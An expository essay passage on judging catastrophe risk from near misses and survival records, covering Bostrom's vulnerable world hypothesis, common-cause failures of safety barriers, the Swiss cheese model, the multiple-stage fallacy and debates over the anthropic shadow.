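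For near misses, the choice depends on the question. Estimating p requires a probability, but closeness and normality can still help investigators decide where to look, because they draw attention to the particular things that kept a challenge from becoming a disaster.

### Changing one circumstance at a time

The counterfactual test uses closeness to examine a success. An investigator imagines one circumstance changed and the rest kept the same, then asks whether the outcome would still have been good. If so, something else was protecting the system. If not, the outcome depended on that circumstance, and the investigator has to find out whether it will be there next time.

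Suppose a car pulls out in front of Ben, the cyclist on the country road, and he stops a metre short of it. He would still have stopped if the car had been red instead of blue, but he might not have if the road had been wet. He will have the same brakes tomorrow, but the road may not be dry.

Changing one thing at a time can miss a weakness. Suppose either of Ben's two brakes would have stopped him in time. He would still have been safe if he had lost only the front brake or only the back one, so he appears not to depend on either. The investigator also has to ask what could disable both at once, such as a mechanic fitting them badly.

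### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines one change to the history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes that a really easy method would have worked instead, such as sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

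In this "easy nukes" world, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because any inventive science student would eventually have found it. Governments could have banned glass, but pieces of it would have remained everywhere. Treaties between states would not have stopped individuals, and Bostrom argues that a small fraction of people would destroy a city out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen. Even if that fraction were only one in ten million, it would amount to 800 people in a population of eight billion.

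In the real world, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation. But those efforts had the help of a physical barrier, because they had to control a scarce material that only large organisations could make. The clean record since 1945 is therefore much weaker evidence that restraint would work for a weapon anyone could build at home. The barrier may also be part of the unidentified "filter" that Shah thought was preventing the worst accidents.

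The scarcity of nuclear material does not explain why the states that had nuclear weapons refrained from using them, so Bostrom also imagines changes in other circumstances. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could have retaliated after a surprise attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Fear that the other side would strike first could then have turned a crisis that passed peacefully into a war.

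Bostrom writes that "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." Whether that is right depends on which sense of closeness we use. A world in which glass and a battery could set off a nuclear explosion would need different physics, so on the modal account we were never near it. But in 1933 nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make, and given the evidence of the time, there may have been a real chance that an easy method existed. Chance given the evidence is the relevant sense for future inventions, because nobody knows yet how hard they will be to make.

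### The urn of inventions and its critics

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world acquires much stronger policing or global governance. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

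The economist Robin Hanson replied to a draft by Bostrom in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Hanson doubts that technology is moving towards easy nukes and warns that more governance has its own dangers. A world authority, for example, could become a single point of failure. Other critics object to the surveillance that Bostrom thinks some inventions would require, because governments could use it to enforce the law selectively or punish legitimate conduct.

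Someone who accepts these objections to Bostrom's forecast and remedies can still agree that the scarcity of fissile material did much to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. The thought experiment shows what would happen if we drew a black ball from the urn, but not how many the urn contains. Bostrom says humanity has "just been lucky" so far, but a long run of harmless draws also fits an urn with few or no black balls and, by Laplace's reasoning, is some evidence for one. That evidence is weaker if newer inventions are more powerful than old ones, because later draws then come from a different mixture.

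### One prediction that held and one that failed

Bostrom's other nuclear example concerns scientists' ability to foresee danger. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before seen on Earth, and wondered whether they could start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the bomb, told his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test, Trinity, confirmed this in 1945.

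Nine years later, American scientists detonated a new thermonuclear bomb in a test named Castle Bravo. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons and thought it would fall between 4 and 8, but it was 15. They had assumed that only one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed even more. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

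Bostrom says we can count ourselves lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation. He imagines a world in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and in which this was as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7. In that world, all life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

The comparison has limits. To predict the yield well, the scientists had to get it right to within about a third, whereas for ignition they only had to establish which side of a threshold the atmosphere was on. An error that more than doubled the yield might not have changed the answer about ignition, depending on how far the atmosphere was from that threshold. But leaving out an important reaction could spoil either calculation.

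Trinity is also weaker evidence for the scientists' methods than it seems. The test could have destroyed the world only if the bomb could ignite the atmosphere and the scientists either missed this or went ahead anyway. Trinity showed that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, but not whether the scientists would have noticed if it could. A careless team would have survived the test as surely as a careful one, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. At Castle Bravo there was a real danger to find, and the scientists missed it. One failure doesn't establish how often such calculations go wrong, but it is a reason to allow for the chance that a safety argument is mistaken.

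Even a correct warning might not have stopped the test. Bostrom imagines that careful work had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. He thinks the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, because they feared a German bomb.

### Which imagined changes should count

An obvious objection to the counterfactual test is that every success fails it, because someone can always imagine a change that would have led to disaster. Ben's brake cable could have snapped, or a stranger could have cut it the night before. If every such change counts, the world will always seem fragile by this test.

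The reply is to weight each change by how likely it was beforehand. For changes that don't overlap, the chance of disaster is

p = the sum, over all the changes, of P(change) × P(disaster if it happens)

The table does this for Ben, with invented figures.

| Change | Chance of the change | Chance of a serious crash if it happens | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is wet | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4% |
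| Ben glances away for half a second | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 | 1% |
| The brake cable snaps | 1 in 100,000 | nearly certain | 0.001% |

The total is about 5 per cent, or one encounter in 20. The snapped cable makes the most frightening story but adds almost nothing to the risk. Glancing away for half a second is a much smaller change than a morning of rain, and the rain adds four times as much to the risk. The size of a change is a poor guide to how much it matters, and so is how easily we can imagine it, although experiments suggest that people often use such cues to judge how close something came to happening.

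Hirvelä and Paterson instead score each possible world by its similarity to ours. The risk of an outcome is the total score of the worlds in which it happens divided by the total for all worlds. In one of their examples, five worlds score 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 3. If disaster happened in one of the worlds scoring 0.7 and in the one scoring 0.1, the risk would be 0.8/3, or 27 per cent. This method makes risks add up, and its result depends on how many worlds end badly, not only on the nearest. But it still gives more weight to small changes than to likely ones. A world in which Ben glanced away would count for more than one in which it had rained all morning, only because it is more like what happened.

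Weighting by probability answers the objection only as far as people can estimate the probabilities. Ben can look up how often it rains, and an airline can check how often a controller works alone at night, but nobody has a similar record for changes to what nature permits. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely it was that nuclear weapons would be easy to make, so his example shows that the difficulty of making them mattered, but not how lucky the world was to have that protection.

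## How several small chances of failure combine

Most catastrophes need several things to go wrong, so estimating p usually means combining several smaller chances. The right way to combine them depends on how the system is built.

Suppose a heart transplant takes ten steps, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong. If a single failure ruins the operation, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and the operation fails about 40 per cent of the time. Engineers call this a series system, and small chances of failure in such a system roughly add up. Ten times 5 per cent is 50 per cent, and the true figure is lower only because some operations go wrong at more than one step.

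In a parallel system, harm occurs only if every part fails. Suppose a hospital doctor orders the wrong dose of a drug. The doctor might catch the mistake on rereading the order, and so might the pharmacist, the nurse who prepares the dose or the nurse who gives it. If each of the four misses one wrong dose in ten, independently of the others, the chance that all four miss it is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

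Both calculations assume that the failures are independent, but the wrong-dose calculation depends far more on that assumption. Without it, the transplant's failure rate could be from 5 per cent, if the failures all occur in the same few operations, to 50 per cent, if no operation has more than one. The chance that all four people miss the wrong dose could be from zero to 10 per cent, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 could be a thousand times too low.

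### When barriers fail together

A common-cause failure is the failure of several barriers for one shared reason. Suppose the hospital is badly short of staff 5 per cent of the time, and everyone is then so rushed that each of the four people misses a wrong dose 60 per cent of the time. On other shifts, each misses 7.4 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.074), so an inspector who tested each person separately would notice no difference. But the chance that all four miss the same wrong dose is now

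0.05 × 0.6⁴ + 0.95 × 0.074⁴ = 0.0065

or 0.65 per cent, about 65 times the figure under independence. Nearly all of these failures happen on short-staffed shifts.

| People who miss the wrong dose | If independent | With shared stress | Likelihood ratio for shared stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 70.1% | 1.1 |
| One | 29.2% | 23.0% | 0.8 |
| Two | 4.9% | 4.4% | 0.9 |
| Three | 0.36% | 1.9% | 5 |
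| All four | 0.01% | 0.65% | 65 |

The last of the four people to check a dose is much more likely to miss an error than the average of 10 per cent suggests. A wrong dose that has got past three people has probably done so on a short-staffed shift, when the fourth is rushed too. The first person has a 10 per cent chance of missing the error. If everyone before them has missed it, the chance is 23 per cent for the second person, 48 per cent for the third and 58 per cent for the fourth. The correct chance that all four miss it is the product of these figures, about 0.65 per cent.

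Suppose the managers think the shared-stress account has a 20 per cent chance of being right, and then learn that a wrong dose got past three people before the fourth caught it. This near miss is about five times as probable under shared stress, so they should raise that chance to about 56 per cent. Their estimate of the chance that a wrong dose reaches the patient rises from 0.14 to 0.37 per cent. An incident in which only one or two people missed the dose would have changed their view very little. Such incidents are far more common, so managers can record many of them without detecting a dangerous weakness.

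A stronger shared cause can give less warning. Suppose that everyone missed every wrong dose on short-staffed shifts, but did well enough on other shifts to keep the average miss rate at 10 per cent. All four people would miss a wrong dose 5 per cent of the time, but exactly three would miss it only about 0.05 per cent of the time. The managers would hardly ever see a near miss that got past three people, and if they did, it would be evidence, by about 7 to 1, that the failures were independent.

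The best remedy depends on whether the misses are independent. If they are, adding a fifth person who also misses one dose in ten cuts the risk to a tenth. In the original shared-stress case, a fifth person who gets just as rushed as the others reduces the risk only from 0.65 to 0.39 per cent. Halving short-staffed shifts instead would reduce it to 0.33 per cent, and adding a fifth check that still works nine times in ten when the hospital is short of staff would reduce it to 0.065 per cent.

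### Slices of cheese

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known description of layered barriers. He compared each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally matter, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a napkin and James Reason added the holes. Wreathall's planes came from "defence in depth", the nuclear industry's practice of putting several protections between a fault and a disaster. Reason extended this to people and management. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese.

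Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are mistakes and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, and can lie dormant for years. They include understaffing, fatigue, poor equipment and alarms that nobody trusts. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one by one, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

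A latent condition such as understaffing can open holes in several slices at once, as in the hospital example. A single decision can do the same. At Chernobyl, operators switched off several safety systems, one after another, for the same reason. A physical accident can also have this effect. When an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the break-up set off several steps in arming a bomb.

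The Swiss cheese picture of accidents makes it easy to overlook that barriers may not fail independently. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes in the barriers as opening and closing at random until they align by chance. Larouzee and Le Coze quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's objection that the model assumes independent barriers and ignores the underlying causes of events. They reply that critics have looked only at the simplified drawing of 2000. A 1993 version by James Reason, who created the model, included a separate path by which managers' decisions weaken the barriers directly.

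Leveson's objection is a fair criticism of the drawing but not of Reason's theory, in which latent conditions cause much of the harm. Most people have seen only the drawing, though, and Perneger found that even health professionals who were comfortable with the model disagreed about what it meant. Most of them thought that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few thought that adding a barrier would. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model. It helps investigators decide what to look for, but finding p still requires measuring how often the holes line up.

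### Whether complex systems must fail

*How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise by Richard Cook, a physician who studied patient safety, argues that complex systems always contain many flaws. No single flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe, and removing them all would cost too much. The systems keep working because they have backup protections and because people work around the flaws. Cook therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for the "root cause" of an accident, since it took all the contributing faults together to cause it.

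Cook says that reviews after an accident nearly always find earlier "proto-accidents" that almost ended in catastrophe. If he is right that every complex system runs with flaws, reviewers would often find them in systems that never had an accident too. As with Sandman's exploded tanks, proto-accidents are a warning only if the system had more of them, or worse ones, than comparable systems that had no accident.

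He also writes that "Catastrophe is always just around the corner", meaning that disaster can occur at almost any time and place. This doesn't give us p, because complex systems may all be capable of catastrophe and still differ a thousandfold in how often it happens.

Near misses are harder to learn from if, as Cook also argues, a system's flaws keep changing. He thinks this already makes an identical accident very unlikely, so a remedy aimed at the last event does little to prevent the next. New safeguards can even add to the danger by making the system more complicated. If he is right, investigators who find out which barrier held also need to find out what kept it working, because the next threat will probably take a different path.

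The sociologist Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems with two features. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. The second, tight coupling, means that one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people cannot step in. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

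Perrow also thought that these systems need two incompatible kinds of management. Complexity calls for people on the spot who can use their own judgement, while tight coupling calls for central control and strict obedience to procedure. Training and extra safety devices could not remove this conflict, so he concluded that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" responded by studying complex, dangerous systems that had few accidents. Reason summarises their work on the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. These organisations seemed to have found a way round Perrow's conflict by running as ordinary hierarchies most of the time, passing control to the experts on the spot in an emergency, and returning to the hierarchy afterwards. They also expected mistakes, rehearsed familiar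 failures and tried to imagine new ones.

These organisations had low incident rates and almost no catastrophic failures "over several years". This is good evidence of a low p for daily challenges, such as landing a jet on a ship. It is much weaker evidence about the rare combinations that worried Perrow, which might not occur in several years even in a badly run organisation. The researchers also chose organisations that had succeeded. To show that the habits caused the success, the researchers would need to know how many organisations with the same habits had failed.

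Perrow's position also has a gap, because complexity and coupling alone don't determine how often accidents happen. An accident that is inevitable in the long run might come once in ten years or once in ten thousand. The high-reliability studies do show that people can be strong barriers in complex systems. They also suggest why records of near misses are incomplete, since a controller who quietly corrects a problem leaves nothing to report.

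### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

An estimate of p can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it is flawed. *Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, accounts for this by averaging the risk if the reasoning is sound and the risk if it is not, weighted by the chance of each.

Suppose the hospital's safety officer reports that a wrong dose gets past all four people 1 time in 10,000, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared-stress account is true. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0065 = 0.00074, about seven times the reported figure. About 88 per cent of that risk comes from the chance that the officer wrongly assumed independence.

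An argument can be unsound because of its theory, its model or its calculations. The chance that it is sound is therefore

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

The physicists who planned the Castle Bravo test understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model. Calculations also go wrong more often than people might expect, even when lives depend on them. Studies of hospital drug charts found dosing errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of doses. *Probing the Improbable* assumes that risk analysts are more careful, but still gives 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations as a reasonable guess.

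A long safety argument is a series system, because one bad step can invalidate it. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, a team of physicists estimated the risk that it would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk they reported. An error could have removed a reason for thinking the collider safe, though it would not have made the collider dangerous.

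Some of the safety work contained errors. The same team wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that their limit was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth within that time. Another group said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of catastrophe left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after criticism. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety argument did not account for the fact that only survivors can look back. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, so the omission had not hidden a danger.

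Independent arguments for the same conclusion work like parallel barriers, since all of them must fail before the conclusion loses its support. *Probing the Improbable* praises Giddings and Mangano's 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. They argued that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and natural ones would already have done visible damage. Even if both claims were wrong, the survival of certain dense stars showed that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly could not exist. Three arguments are much better than one, but these rely on some of the same physics, so multiplying their chances of failure would repeat the mistake about the four people in the hospital.

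The allowance for error matters when someone has identified a possible mechanism for disaster and a safety argument is the main reason to dismiss it. This reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can be certain that, for example, dropping a pencil won't end the world. *Probing the Improbable* argues that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, which makes disaster just as likely if we don't drop it.

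### Six stages of doom

Wrongly treating barriers as independent can also make a success look too unlikely. In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2 per cent. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages, and that if he had a 50 per cent chance at each, his chance of surviving them all was 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent (*Donald Trump's six stages of doom*, HotAir, 2015, an extract from Silver's article). Trump won the nomination the following year.

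His victory alone does not prove that the forecast was bad, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Treating it as proof would be outcome bias. The victory is still evidence against the forecast, because it was six times as likely if the true chance was 12 per cent as if it was 2 per cent. In an essay quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver decided that 2 per cent had been too low and that 10 or 15 per cent would have been reasonable.

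*The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver said the main problem was that his figures were "subjective odds" and did not come from a statistical model. The modern nomination system dates only from 1972, so there was little history to build one from. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) adds that the data had long pointed towards Trump and that Silver had gone beyond them.

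*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) gives a simpler reason to think the 1.6 per cent estimate was wrong. The race began with 17 candidates, and each had to get through a similar series of stages. If each had a 1.6 per cent chance, their chances would add up to only 27 per cent, although somebody had to win. Trump was leading in the polls, so it is hard to see why his chance should have been so far below the average of 1 in 17, even if, as Silver could reply, he faced special obstacles such as a party that badly wanted to stop him.

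Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam think the deeper problem is that the stages aren't independent, because whatever helps a candidate through one tends to help with the others. Suppose Trump's support is equally likely to be solid or shallow, and his chance of surviving each stage is 90 per cent if it is solid and 10 per cent if it is shallow. Seen from the start, his chance at any single stage is 50 per cent, as Silver assumed. But his chance of surviving all six is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or 27 per cent, which is 17 times Silver's figure. If he survives the first stage, his support is probably solid, so his chance at the second rises to 82 per cent. If he survives that too, his chance at the third rises to 89 per cent.

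Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His explanation, which Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that people often estimate the chance of each stage from their present beliefs, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have happened. Even those who try to imagine the earlier successes tend to change their minds less than they would if they saw them happen. People also overlook other routes to the same result and prefer probabilities in the middle of the range. Someone who never puts any stage above 80 per cent will give a ten-stage event at most an 11 per cent chance and a twenty-stage event about 1 per cent, even if every stage is nearly certain.

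Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and that he could see only one realistic route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles. He accepts that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, and that in his first version the obstacles labelled "other" came to an implausible 75 per cent. But he thinks that dividing a question into steps is usually better than estimating the answer directly, and that two examples of failure are too few to show otherwise.

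Kaufman is right about the mathematics, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct even when the stages depend on one another. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, claims that people who use the method still get answers that are systematically too low, though its author was only 75 per cent confident of being largely right. If so, the error comes from the probabilities people assign, and forecasters who estimate AI risk through long chains of steps face the same problem.

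The preference for middling probabilities can also exaggerate a risk. If someone lists ten independent ways for a disaster to happen and gives each a 10 per cent chance, the total comes to 65 per cent, and adding more items pushes it towards certainty. The same preference may explain part of Galef's puzzle, since 25 per cent is an easy figure to give for a frightening crisis whose real risk is unknown. A useful check is to divide the question differently, or estimate the total directly, and see whether the answers agree.

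Multiplying probabilities is safest when people can count what happens at each stage. In Kaufman's example, a business estimates how many potential customers will eventually buy something by measuring what share of the people who reach each step go on to the next. These shares are already conditional because each one counts only the people who reached that step. A record of near misses can provide the same kind of figure if it shows how many challenges got past each barrier and how many of those the next barrier stopped.

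## Whether survivors can trust their own record

In Julia Galef's puzzle about ten dangerous crises, the world's survival was strong evidence that a typical crisis carried much less than a 25 per cent risk of war. That reasoning treated survival like any other result, but if a crisis had killed everyone, nobody would have been left to record it. Historians will always find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was, so their record may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

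Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that survivors systematically underestimate the frequency of events that could have killed them all. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could live to observe. For example, nobody could ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre-wide asteroid that struck the Earth within the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look. Almost no known craters are both large and recent, but that alone doesn't establish a shadow, because if large impacts are rare, few would have happened recently anyway.

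Their main example is a volcanic eruption large enough to threaten humanity. In each period of a million years, it has a chance P = 0.5 of happening, and humanity has a chance Q = 0.1 of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets like this. After one period, 500 have had no eruption. The other 500 have had one, and people survive on only 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have an eruption in their past, or 1 in 11. In general, the share is

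PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The true chance of an eruption is 1/2, which is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. The gap widens as eruptions become deadlier. If every eruption were fatal, survivors would never find one in their past, whatever the true rate. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for such events we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

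They thought the problem was worst for dangers that scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, where an explosion would not have killed anyone on Earth. Scientists could likewise use the Moon's craters to estimate how often asteroids hit, but they can't yet date enough craters precisely.

### Why the record may be reliable after all

The figure of 1/11 is correct, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors should not multiply the rate they observe by 5.5. The calculation uses a known P to predict what survivors will see, whereas real survivors can see the record and have to infer P from it.

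The shadow resembles survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical of everyone who faced a danger. Suppose a researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose only people who had lived to 100. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be very good evidence. In both cases, nobody aged 100 could have died of a heart attack at 60. But reaching 100 is informative only in the second case, and Thomas argues that humanity's long survival is informative in the same way.

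Suppose survivors know that Q is 0.1 and find one eruption in the past eleven periods. They want to compare P = 1/11, the estimate from taking the record at face value, with P = 1/2, the corrected estimate.

| What the survivors learn | Chance if P = 1/2 | Chance if P = 1/11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | P = 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | P = 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
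| Both facts together | 0.054% | 3.9% | P = 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

Long survival is evidence of a low rate, because frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone. But once survivors have taken their survival into account, even one eruption is evidence of a rate higher than 1/11, because survivors tend to have had few eruptions. These two effects cancel out, so someone who ignored survival and just counted one eruption in eleven periods would also favour P = 1/11 by 72 to 1.

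Ćirković and colleagues' correction applies the second step but not the first. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, the error a doctor makes by looking only at a test result and forgetting how common the disease is.

The cancellation is exact because, given k eruptions, the chance that none was fatal is Qᵏ, whatever the value of P. Thomas illustrates this with Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Each time it does, his dog has a known chance of barking, but the dog never barks. Until Jacob counts the heads, the silence is evidence that there were few of them, but after that it adds no information about the coin.

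Jacob would exist whether or not the dog was silent, though, so Thomas adds a Martian called Jill. Nothing threatens life on Mars, so she would have noticed if an eruption had ended life on Earth. She studies the Earth's record and estimates P just as Jacob estimates the bias of his coin. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything she knows about both planets. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

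### The premise a critic would reject

Thomas assumes that people who know who they are should match their probabilities to known chances. If a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, Jacob should be 50 per cent confident in heads. Almost everyone accepts this for ordinary coins. A critic could answer that the rule properly applies earlier, to someone who doesn't yet know which person they are.

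The two versions of the rule can conflict when the event affects how many people exist. Suppose one possible world contains 10 people and another contains 100. Someone who knows only that they are a person has a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the first world and a 1 in 100 chance in the second. Learning "I am Jacob" therefore favours the smaller world by 10 to 1. If a fatal eruption would leave fewer people, Jill can use the critic's rule and conclude that eruptions are more likely than their known chance, even before she examines the record.

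Thomas expects disagreement here and replies that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how many people a coin flip will eventually affect. He would keep the usual rule for people in normal situations and accept whatever follows for someone who has no idea who or where they are. That seems reasonable, since otherwise Jacob would have to forecast the population of the universe before he could estimate the bias of his coin. But probability theory alone doesn't settle this choice between principles.

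### When the chance of surviving is the unknown

In Thomas's example, people know how deadly an eruption is and want to know how often eruptions happen. With nuclear close calls, historians have a partial idea of r, the rate of challenges, because archives reveal many of the false alarms and crises. But they don't know p, the chance that a challenge ends in catastrophe, which corresponds to 1 − Q for the volcano.

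Suppose that there have been n periods with at most one challenge in each, and that k of them contained a challenge. The probability of seeing k challenges and no catastrophe is proportional to

rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (1 − p)ᵏ

The first part contains only r and is the formula for counting any kind of event, while the second contains only p. If the initial beliefs about r and p were independent, survival doesn't distort the estimate of r and is evidence only about p. When the deadliness of each event was already known, survival added nothing to a full count of events. Here, historians are trying to learn that deadliness, and survival is the main evidence about it.

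Ćirković and colleagues give the same formula in a more general version of their model. They start by treating every value of r and p as equally plausible, then consider a record of two disasters in four periods. The average estimate of r is then 1/2, the same as the count alone would give, and the average estimate of p falls from 1/2 to 1/4. They note that the more disasters survivors find in their past, the less likely it is that such disasters are extremely deadly. This fits Thomas's conclusion better than their own figure of 5.5 does.

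Surviving ten known crises is 16 times as probable if p is 1 per cent as if p is 25 per cent. If Jill had watched the crises from Mars, she would count the Earth's survival as good evidence that its defences are strong. On Thomas's argument, people on Earth should draw the same conclusion.

Someone could object that people should never count their own survival as evidence, since they could not have observed anything else. The likelihood ratio would then be 1 instead of 16, and the peaceful end of the Cold War would not be evidence about p.

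*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) tests this view with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and live. If survival is no evidence, you still have no idea which gun you hold, so you should be equally willing to keep it or switch for a second round. But if you plan from the start to keep the same gun, you have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds. If you plan to switch, your chance is about 1 in 1,000, because you must pull the dangerous gun's trigger once.

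In the comments on Crisford's post, Jonas Moss defended the opposite view, that survivors see only the worlds in which they survive and must calculate within those worlds. He later withdrew his arguments because the example of the guns persuaded him that this view was incoherent. Someone who holds it treats survival as certain when learning about the past but not when deciding what to do next.

A similar exchange took place in the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that shared Thomas's paper under the same title. Will Howard, a commenter, imagined a game in which players draw balls from a jar, put each one back, and lose as soon as they draw a red one. After many rounds, the remaining players can either draw again or accept a fixed 10 per cent risk of losing. They have seen only green balls, so they will all think red is rare and choose to draw. Howard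 objected that they would do so even if red were common.

Howard then simulated the game and changed his mind. To see why, suppose that 1,000 players have jars in which 1 per cent of the balls are red, and another 1,000 have jars in which half are. After ten draws, about 904 players from the first group remain and only one from the second. If all 905 draw again, about 10 will lose, compared with about 90 if they all accept the fixed risk. The player with the dangerous jar is badly misled, but such players are very rare among the survivors. Bayes's rule already allows for this, as long as the players began with reasonable beliefs about the jars.

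### Counting yourself among the observers

Philosophers use two main rules for reasoning from the fact that you exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers exist.

A commenter on *How good is humanity at coordination?* worked out how much the choice between them could matter for nuclear war. Suppose it is equally likely that humans are competent or incompetent at handling dangerous technology, with these illustrative chances:

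| Outcome | If humans are competent | If humans are incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives | 70% | 10% |
| Only 5% of people survive | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone dies | 10% | 70% |

The commenter assumed that there are many worlds like ours and limited the reference class to people alive this year, all of whom have survived.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the likelihood of seeing an undamaged world is the share of living people who would see one. That share is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 70/71 if humans are competent and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 10/11 if they are incompetent. Because the dead aren't counted, nearly everyone alive is in an undamaged world either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.08, and belief in human competence rises from 50 to about 52 per cent.

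Under the self-indication assumption, the larger number of people left alive by competence also counts. If humans are competent, there are 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 times as many people in undamaged worlds, so the odds become 7 to 1 in favour of competence and the belief in it rises to 87.5 per cent. Bayes's rule gives the same answer if you ignore observers and compare the 70 per cent and 10 per cent chances of an undamaged world.

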